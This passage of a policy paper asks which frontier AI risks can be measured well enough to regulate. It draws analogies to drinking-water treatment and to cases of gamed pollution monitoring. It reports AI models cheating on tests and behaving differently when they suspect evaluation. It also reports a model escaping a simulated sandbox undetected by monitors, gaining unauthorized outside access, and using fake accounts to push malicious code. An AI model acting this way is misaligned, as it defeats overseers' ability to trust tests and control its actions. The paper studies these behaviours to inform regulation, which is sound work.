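Regulators also can't count the germs that each plant removes, so they give a plant credit for each stage of treatment. A conventional plant adds chemicals that make particles clump together, lets the clumps settle and then filters the water. Logs add up, because a filter that lets through 1 germ in 100, followed by a disinfectant that spares 1 in 100, leaves 1 in 10,000. With EPA's usual credits for a well-run conventional plant, the totals are:

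| Logs | *Giardia* | Viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Required in total | 3 | 4 |
| Credit for settling and filtering | 2.5 | 2 |
| Left for the disinfectant | 0.5 | 2 |

The effect of chlorine depends on CT, its concentration in milligrams per litre multiplied by the contact time in minutes. Tables in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Filtration and Disinfection* (1989) give the CT needed to kill 99.9% of *Giardia* cysts. For water at 10 °C with a pH of 7.5 and 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, the required CT is 134.

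Suppose a plant has no filters, so its chlorine must provide all 3 logs. If the plant keeps the water at that concentration for 150 minutes, its CT is 150. The operator divides 150 by the 134 required at 10 °C to get 1.12, and the plant passes because the ratio is at least 1. If the water cools to 5 °C, the required CT rises to 179 and the ratio falls to 0.84, so the operator must add chlorine or hold the water longer. If a filtered plant needs only half a log from chlorine, the required CT is about a sixth as large, or roughly 22 at 10 °C. EPA assumes in its tables that chlorine kills viruses much faster than *Giardia*, so that CT also covers the 2 logs left for viruses.

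The operator can therefore run the plant without testing the water for cysts. At an unfiltered plant, staff measure temperature and acidity at least once a day, and chlorine and contact time when flow is highest. At a filtered plant, they typically check turbidity (cloudiness) every four hours. The 1989 rule requires conventional filters to keep turbidity at or below 0.5 units in 95% of each month's readings and never above 5 units, though later rules tightened this for many systems. Most systems continuously monitor the chlorine entering the distribution pipes, and its concentration may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours.

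A treatment technique can contain many numeric limits. These limits apply to the safeguard instead of the germs, but an official can enforce them much as they would a discharge limit.

### Where the chain can break

Each step from the health goal to the chlorine reading depends on an assumption, and by 1994 EPA had reason to doubt several of them. It cited a study of 66 water systems in which researchers found *Giardia* or another parasite, *Cryptosporidium*, in the treated water of 39%. Meeting the turbidity standards did not ensure that water was free of parasites, since 78% of the systems where researchers found them met those standards. Many of the organisms may have been dead, but by a risk model's estimate, 24% of the 66 systems might miss the health goal.

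Dirty rivers were part of the problem. EPA calculated from the same data that about 45% of the source waters contained at least 100 cysts per 100 litres. By the formula above, such water needs more than 5 logs of treatment, but the rule required only 3. Many plants already provided 4 to 6 logs, so they were protecting customers by exceeding the requirement.

Plants also had a reason to disinfect less. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in water to form by-products that may cause cancer, and EPA was preparing stricter numeric limits on them, which a plant could meet by disinfecting less. EPA estimated that lowering the limit for one group of by-products from 100 to 75 micrograms per litre, without also strengthening the treatment rule, could cause as many as 10,000 extra *Giardia* illnesses per million people a year in some systems, which is 100 times the health goal. Limiting a measurable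 hazard may therefore increase another hazard that regulators can't measure.

The 1989 rule also set no treatment requirement for *Cryptosporidium*, because EPA lacked data on how common it was and how well treatment removed it. The parasite resists chlorine much better than *Giardia* does. In 1993 an outbreak in Milwaukee caused an estimated 400,000 cases of diarrhoea and apparently several deaths. EPA (2006) later issued a rule for the parasite. The current regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires systems to test their source water to determine how much additional treatment they need, which is closer to the calculation for each river.

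### A feasibility test in four steps

The statutes, cases and drinking-water example suggest a test that a lawmaker could apply to any hazard, including those from AI:

1. **Can anyone measure the harm, or the hazard that causes it, in time to act?** If so, set a limit on it, provided that one limit can reasonably apply to everyone covered.
2. **If not, can anyone measure a proxy?** If there is no proxy, go to step 4.
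3. **Is the link from the proxy to the harm known?** If so, set a limit on the proxy.
4. **If no proxy is good enough, can anyone measure how well a safeguard works?** If so, require the safeguard and set limits on how it must perform.

The first step is to determine whether measurement is possible, even if the regulator doesn't yet have the data. A regulator in EPA's position in *Sierra Club* should order the measurements before giving up on a numeric limit. The proviso comes from the lead case, and a regulator could easily abuse it because almost any company can argue that its circumstances are special.

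The water-permit rule contains a useful model for the third step. The Code of Federal Regulations sets four conditions for a permit that limits an "indicator parameter" in place of a pollutant for which the state has no numeric standard. The permit must name the pollutant that the limit is meant to control. Officials must publish a finding that meeting the limit will control that pollutant sufficiently. The discharger must keep monitoring to show that this remains true. The permit must also allow officials to change it if the limit no longer controls the pollutant sufficiently. Turbidity alone would probably not meet the second condition for parasites, because many systems had clear water with parasites in it.

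Germs in tap water pass the fourth step because researchers can test a safeguard under much harsher conditions than it will normally face. They can add a large, known number of cysts to a tank, treat the water and count the survivors. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a system that uses a disinfectant other than chlorine prove its performance through "challenge studies" of this kind, and a system with a new type of filter can use a pilot plant. The results are useful only if the test resembles real conditions. Viruses in rivers often clump together or cling to debris, which makes them harder to kill than the separated viruses in the laboratory studies that EPA's virus tables are based on.

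If a hazard fails all four steps, a regulator can still impose a general duty or require a practice that experts have good reason to think will help, as EPA did when it told demolition crews to wet asbestos. *Costle* supports adding a duty to monitor and a date for reconsidering the rule, because a hazard that fails the test now may pass it later. EPA had already set numeric limits for mine runoff, which it found more predictable than other runoff because mines were relatively confined and had a longer history of regulation.

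## How well frontier AI risks can be measured

To apply the feasibility test to frontier AI, a lawmaker has to know what can be measured about a model and how accurately. The candidates, roughly from easiest to hardest to measure, are training compute, development spending, tested capability, the performance of safeguards, recorded incidents and the probability of a catastrophe. Training compute and development spending are the least closely related to harm.

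### Compute and spending

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common approximation for language models is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

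An inspector can check the figure against the hardware. If 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each run at 40% of that speed for 87 days, they also perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If they actually ran at 35%, the total falls to 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but this error is small compared with the tenfold gap between the two thresholds.

Deciding what to count is harder. A developer may train several versions and keep one, or use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. If the law ignores the large model's contribution, the smaller one can look much weaker than it is.

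Even an exact count of training compute predicts harm poorly. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in what they learned and in how reliably they refuse dangerous requests. Falling training costs further weaken the link between compute and harm.

Spending can be measured from a company's accounts, and most errors come from how it is defined. Suppose a developer uses 400 million chip-hours from a business partner. At $2 an hour it has spent $800 million, and at $3 it has spent $1.2 billion, so whether it crosses the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion line depends on the price the partners agree on. Spending also includes failed projects and high salaries, which add no danger. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible measure. It reflects how far a harm could spread, but nobody knows it until after release.

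### Test scores

Tested capability is closer to harm, but it is measured with sampling error. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its scores have a margin of error, as an opinion poll's do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 real decisions from biology laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria, with a 95% interval from 34% to 48%. If a law capped the score at 45%, nobody could tell from this result whether the model complied. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it from about 7 points to 2 would take about 245 tasks ((7/2)² × 20).

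Models often refuse to answer when the subject is dangerous. A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguard, but not about what the model could do for someone who got past it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) runs each model ten times on tasks relevant to biosecurity and compares it with qualified biologists, who had up to five hours per task. It corrects its scores for refusals, and marks a score as low-confidence if the model refused at least half the time.

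A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. If one model scores 98% and a much more dangerous successor scores 99%, a regulator relying on the score would see almost no difference. Comparisons with human experts also stop being informative once models outperform the experts, which often happens sooner. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. That model has already passed any trigger set at "expert level" on the test, so such a trigger would give no further warning about stronger models.

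Cheating distorts scores too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detection system may miss some cases. A model that cheats may lack the skill the task was meant to test, but the cheating may require a skill that worries the testers more.

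Developers therefore have to judge a model's capability rather than simply read it off a scale. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity, for example, is described in words, so OpenAI had to judge when the evidence was enough to say that Astra met it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed on 18 August 2026 that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might meet the threshold. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI said it believed that Astra did.

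### Whether AI helps a novice

For misuse, the more relevant quantity is how much better people do with a model than without it. Safety researchers call this "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term because the term implies that AI helps. Researchers usually measure it by comparing novices given AI and the internet with novices given only the internet.

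The largest public trial in a real laboratory found little difference between novices with and without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus. One group could use leading mid-2025 models with their safety filters off. In that group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without AI.

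With so few successes, the result is compatible with very different effects. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. By the usual calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

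Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling all five tasks after the trial, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. Both findings suggest a modest benefit.

Wrong advice from the models may explain more of the low success rate than the original analysis suggested. In one task, that analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the planning stage right, but only 12 of them succeeded at the bench, which pointed to a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the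 bench could have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the trial's models made. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, but a regulator in December 2026 couldn't safely apply its result to current ones.

On computer-based tasks the effect was much larger. Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices working on biology problems for up to 13 hours, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so they were not getting the most out of it. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their effort, and the tasks did not include the laboratory work that most people in the other trial failed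 to complete.

Other studies are also hard to combine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant effect, followed by one in which Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions. If so, trials with novices leave out the people whom AI would help most.

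What a trial shows about risk also depends on its comparison group. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether its Beam model helped novices more than a rival's model, Kimi K3. The trial covered one pathogen and found no statistically significant difference. Even a precise finding of no difference would have shown only that Beam was no worse than Kimi K3, which could itself be dangerous.

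Schachner's case study *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) suggests that AI agents make it easier for novices to start hacking exercises by giving them an overview and guidance. A case study can't supply a figure for uplift like those from the biology trials. But the user's skill matters less once a model can find and exploit flaws without human guidance, as OpenAI believes Astra can, and testers can then measure the model by itself.

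### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests depend on a model behaving as it would elsewhere, and that assumption is getting weaker. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic used different tests and a different definition. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic counts only cases where signs of awareness inside the model are linked to a specific choice it made. A model can consider whether it is in a test without acting any differently. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

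Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results. Suppose a model takes forbidden actions in 5% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of tasks that it takes to be tests, and that it suspects a test in 900 of 1,000 runs. The testers would expect to see 9 forbidden actions in those runs and 5 in the other 100, or 1.4% overall, and would underestimate the real rate by more than two thirds. (All these figures are invented.)

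According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test. The scores would be the same in either case, but only improved training would justify some confidence in the newer models.

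A failed test is important evidence about a model, and more informative than a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Drinking-water engineers don't face this problem, because a *Giardia* cyst can't detect that it is being tested.

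### Safeguards

A safeguard with a fixed function is easier to measure. To check OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a research job, staff can order a halt and time how long the job's output continues. After a hundred drills, they would know the slowest time as well as the average. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

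But the 35 seconds start only when the order is given. If staff take six hours to notice a problem and another hour to decide what to do, the model runs for seven hours before the limit applies. The time from the first forbidden action to the halt would track harm better, but it is harder to measure because testers have to stage a realistic incident without warning the people on duty.

Filters that block dangerous answers need a different kind of test. Take a limit of 1 usable answer in 10,000 requests for weapons help. If testers send *n* independent requests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p* once:

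(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Testers need about 30,000 requests to test for a rate of 1 in 10,000, and a computer can send that many quickly. However, the result holds only for requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker searches for unusual ones.

Testers can measure the attacker's effort instead. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) states that the time AISI's experts took to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system remained vulnerable. A law could require a model to withstand attacks by a skilled team for a set number of hours. The figure would depend heavily on the team, and it would overstate the protection if one successful attacker could share the method with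 others.

Monitors, which watch an AI agent and raise an alarm or block its actions, are harder to judge because their performance depends on the model they watch. AISI's researchers told models to try to escape a simulated isolated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest environment succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI did not identify, reached 32%. The test used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

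The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest environment, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). Under a legal limit of 20%, the model would pass if refusals were included in the total and fail if they were excluded.

Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best among the models tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehaviour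 that takes long reasoning to carry out. But a regulator would have to measure its reliability again for every new model, whereas a water company can use the same chlorine tables for decades.

### Incidents

An incident proves that a type of failure is possible, but it can be counted only if someone finds it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as serious. Its first count was a quarter too low, even though it was searching its own records. Counts of criminal misuse are probably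 much less complete, because criminals have good reason to hide it.

All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, and a configuration error had connected the test machines to the internet. The number of incidents therefore reflects the partner's mistake as well as how the models tend to behave.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs (21%). This is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate for ordinary customers could be very different.

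In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted but still judged the incident serious. Near misses like this show which safeguards failed, but not how often such a failure would end in catastrophe. A rising count of near misses may only mean that companies are looking harder.

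Measuring risks can itself be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October. A law that depended on those tests would have had no new results in the meantime.

### The probability of a catastrophe

A risk limit in the strict sense requires a probability. Nobody can estimate that probability by counting past AI catastrophes, so an analyst has to list the steps that could lead to one, estimate the probability of each and combine them. A small disagreement about one step can determine whether the combined estimate exceeds the limit.

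Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that untrained people carry out a deadly biological attack without AI, and that the government will tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points. Both figures are invented, but the trials supply candidates for the missing one, the factor by which a model improves the attackers' chances:

| Source of the factor | Factor | Increase in yearly risk | Within the limit? |
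|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, central estimate | 1.42 | 0.042 points | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, upper end | 2.62 | 0.162 points | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, central estimate | 4.16 | 0.316 points | No |

These factors come from laboratory exercises and questions on a screen. They don't measure success at a real attack, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table suggests.

Experts have to estimate the other steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how many would use the model. Suppose a risk model multiplies four such estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, and gives a central estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the result is uncertain by a factor of 3<sup>√4</sup> = 9. The upper end is then about 1 in 11,000, just under a limit of 1 in 10,000. But if an expert who is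 too optimistic about one step is too optimistic about all of them, the factor is 3<sup>4</sup> = 81. The upper end is then about 1 in 1,200, roughly eight times the limit, and asking more experts doesn't remove an error they all share.

Aviation regulators work with far smaller probabilities. By the formula for filters, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure to show directly that the rate is no more than one per billion flight-hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the aircraft's parts. In a simplified case, if an aircraft needs only one of three independent systems to land safely, and each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion flight-hours.

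A developer could attempt the same calculation with three safeguards. If a filter, a monitor and an isolated machine each let through 1 dangerous attempt in 100 and fail independently, together they would let through 1 in a million. But if whatever defeats the filter also has a 1 in 2 chance of defeating each of the others, the combined rate is 1 in 400 (1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2), which is 2,500 times as high. AISI's results give some reason to expect the second case, since a more capable model strains several safeguards at once. Aircraft engineers also worry about shared causes of failure, but they can look for them in decades of records.

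### Whether a risk limit should bind

Koessler and colleagues gave the standard argument for caution about risk thresholds in 2024. They would let a company use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and also compare its risk estimate directly with a maximum when deciding whether to train or release a model. The number should not settle either decision alone.

Besides finding the estimates unreliable, they object that a strict limit would reward companies for producing low ones, and that setting it would require difficult moral choices, such as how to weigh harms against benefits and how much precaution may cost. Other industries make such choices openly. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

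They also saw advantages in stating a maximum level of risk. A maximum makes a company act on its risk estimates, stops managers from deciding how much risk is acceptable after they have seen what safety would cost, and leaves the company free to find better safeguards.

Since then, researchers have learned more about several of the inputs. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research covering more than 30 frontier systems. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial results in February 2026, and Anthropic and AISI disclosed their incidents that summer. But Koessler and colleagues' warning about risk estimates still holds. They preferred capability thresholds partly because capability was easier to evaluate than risk. Saturated benchmarks and test awareness have reduced that advantage by making capability evaluations less dependable.

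In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It aspires to make these documents safety cases, meaning full arguments from evidence about the risk, but doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

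Outsiders have also had little chance to check the companies' estimates. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

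The case for binding limits starts with the question of who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that laws requiring only transparency leave developers "grading their own homework". Hadfield supported the draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act because a federal body, working with outside experts, would have set the acceptable level of risk. Independent verifiers would then have tested the models, and an attorney general could have asked a court to block any that were too dangerous. Hadfield, who helped to develop this system of verifiers, concedes that the necessary tests do not exist yet, but argues that a guaranteed market for verification would pay for their development.

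Hadfield does not name a number, but aviation and British nuclear regulators do, and they require companies to show that they meet the limit. This suggests that unreliable estimates are a reason to delay a model rather than drop the limit. In the example with four expert estimates, a regulator that required the upper end to be below 1 in 10,000 would refuse permission until the developer had better evidence or better safeguards.

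That argument answers part of Koessler and colleagues' objection, but companies could still produce artificially low estimates. If no developer could produce credible evidence, the limit would amount to a ban, and lawmakers should debate it as one. Nuclear regulators can demand proof because operators have a recognized way of supplying it. Until something similar exists for AI, a binding limit on the probability of catastrophe seems premature. But the case for having a public body, rather than each developer, choose the acceptable level of risk doesn't depend on precise measurement.

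OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company suggests checking first how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify where the threshold should be or what would count as a pass.

### Three risks under the feasibility test

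The four steps of the feasibility test give different answers for biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control:

| Can anyone measure... | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| the harm or hazard in time? | No | In part | No |
| a proxy? | Yes, help given to novices | Yes, success against test networks | Yes, forbidden actions in tests |
| the link from proxy to harm? | No | Roughly | No |
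| how well a safeguard works? | In part | In part | Yes for halting, less so for monitoring |

Waiting to count biological attacks would be intolerable, and the best proxy has an unknown link to harm because results in on-screen tests differ so much from results in the laboratory. Regulators are therefore left with setting rules for safeguards. They could require filters and set a minimum time that the filters must withstand a skilled team's attempts to bypass them. They could also require developers to repeat trials with human participants as models improve, because existing trials quickly become outdated.

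Cyberattacks are frequent enough to count, but only after the damage is done, and investigators will often be unable to tell which model an attacker used. Test performance is a better proxy for real-world ability than it is in biology, because breaking into a realistic test network is much like breaking into a real one. A regulator could therefore use test results to decide who may have access to a model. Capping the score itself would be harder to justify, since defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws. How much harm a given score implies depends on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders fix the flaws it finds.

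Test awareness undermines measurement most for loss of control, because the hazard is how a model behaves when it detects no oversight. A low rate of forbidden actions in tests can't support a limit on its own, although a high rate is a good reason to stop. Physical safeguards are more promising because an inspector can check whether a training machine is connected to the internet and time how long a halt takes, regardless of whether the model detects the inspection. Limits on monitors are also possible, but they would need to specify the type of environment, how to treat refusals and which model the monitor has to catch.

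## How limits and duties are gamed

Even when a regulator can measure a hazard, anyone who would lose money or status from a bad reading has a reason to interfere with the measurement. Under environmental law, companies and local officials have changed when and where pollution happens, which samples reach the laboratory and how a product behaves during its test.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

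US counties have to keep airborne particles below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and its government can lose federal highway money. Many monitors trap particles on a filter that staff have to collect and analyse by hand, so EPA has let a large share of them run only one day in six, on dates it publishes before each year begins.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days in every six when these monitors were off. A NASA satellite passed over each area at about 10:30 every morning and recorded how much sunlight particles in the air blocked, whether or not the monitor on the ground was running. From 2001 to 2013, the air around these monitors held 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. Weather and business don't follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. The gap also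 disappeared when a monitor was retired, and there was no gap around monitors that ran every day.

A gap of 1.6% is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it widened to more than 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the limit, and almost vanished after a spell of clean air. Suppose a county's air contains 16 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on five days and 7% less, or 14.9, on the sixth, the only day the monitor runs. The true average is 15.8, above the long-run limit of 15 that applied at the time, but the monitor records 14.9 and the county passes. Real records were probably less distorted, since the gap was this wide only when recent readings were close to the limit.

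Local governments appear to have helped reduce pollution on monitoring days. Zou found that officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely on those days to ask the public to pollute less. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they may find it easy to pause for a day.

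### Upstream of the monitor

A water monitor detects pollution from a factory just upstream but not from one just downstream. China built its national network of river stations in the 1990s and chose most sites for scientific reasons, such as the depth and speed of the water. From 2003, the central government began to consider the readings when promoting local officials.

In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, He, Wang and Zhang compared polluting factories upstream and downstream of the stations. Factories a short distance apart should be similar, so a sudden difference at the station suggests officials treated the two sides differently. Upstream factories emitted over 57% less chemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste consumes as it breaks down, than downstream ones. Their productivity was also over 24% lower, largely because they had spent money on cleaning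 up, which does not raise output.

The evidence suggests that officials were responsible for the productivity gap. The gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries, and it came mostly from cities whose leaders could still be promoted. Upstream factories also paid more in emission fees than downstream ones, although they emitted less.

The gap was especially large at automated stations, where readings are harder to falsify. He and colleagues infer from this that officials had been manipulating the readings at manual stations. Automation seems to have stopped one kind of gaming and encouraged another, because officials who could no longer alter the readings had to clean up the water being measured.

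The policy still had some effect. Average readings improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-point scale between 2002 and 2007, and industrial emissions fell nationally. But the readings probably overstate the improvement, because they missed the factories that officials had the least reason to regulate.

Officials can also concentrate on the pollutant the rules target. Chen, Kahn and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that rules for the Yangtze focused on chemical oxygen demand and gave local officials little reason to reduce more harmful pollutants.

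### Samples that nobody could take

Southern Water treats sewage at 365 works in southern England, about 300 of which have numeric limits on what they discharge. Since 2009, English water companies have taken their own samples and reported the results to the Environment Agency. If no waste water was flowing when the sampler arrived, the agency assumed, under its guidance, that the works would have passed. Under a parallel sampling programme, based on a European directive, the company had to come back another day.

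Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator for water companies in England and Wales, described how Southern Water's staff exploited the more generous rule. Sampling dates should have been secret, but employees circulated lists of upcoming ones. Staff then took waste water away by tanker, or pumped it round inside the works, so that none came out while the sampler was there.

Southern Water later reviewed 584 "no flow" events from 2010 to 2017 and concluded that staff had probably staged 170 of them. For 2013–14, it had reported that 5 of 298 works failed. The corrected number was 12, which lowered compliance from 98.3% to 96.0%. Small changes in compliance could cost the company a lot of money. From 2015, Ofwat's price controls charged it about £1.87 million a year for every 0.1 percentage point below 97.7%, up to £16.8 million. With 293 works counted, each additional failure once compliance was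 below 97.7% cost about £6.4 million until the charge reached its maximum.

Ofwat demanded internal documents from Southern Water in June 2017, and the company found the evidence that November while collecting emails to answer the request. In a statement in Reuters' *Former Southern Water CEO charged with fraud for ‘manipulating’ wastewater testing* (2026), Southern Water said it had reported the failures as soon as it identified them. According to Ofwat, the company did not disclose its investigation until March 2018, four months after starting it.

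Ofwat calculated that Southern Water had avoided £75 million in charges. It considered a penalty of £37.7 million appropriate but reduced this to £3 million after the company agreed to return about £123 million to customers, most of it for the avoided charges. Southern Water therefore gained £75 million and later gave up about £126 million. Leaving aside the criminal law, on those figures a company would still expect to profit if it put its chance of discovery below about 60%.

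The Environment Agency's *Record £90m fine for Southern Water following EA prosecution* reports a later criminal case, in 2021, but that fine was for 6,971 illegal sewage discharges, not for the missing samples. In July 2026, according to the agency's *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*, four former employees, including the former chief executive, faced a charge of conspiracy to defraud over the sampling. The agency has yet to prove these allegations in court.

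*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US air monitors and found clusters with signs of strategic shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

### A car that recognized its test

Volkswagen gamed emission limits by changing its cars rather than the test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during an official test. In normal driving, the worst emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

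Volkswagen's software recognized a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These readings are predictable because the federal test follows a fixed procedure. In the laboratory, for instance, the car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers.

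A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had asked researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens, in the laboratory and on the road. The puzzling results led EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen admitted to the device in September 2015 after the agencies demanded an explanation. In 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, together about $7,300 per vehicle.

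Volkswagen's cars were clean in the laboratory, so more precise laboratory instruments would not have exposed the cheating. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test poses the same problem, but it may do so without anyone deliberately programming it to, as Volkswagen's engineers had to do with their software.

### Staying outside the count

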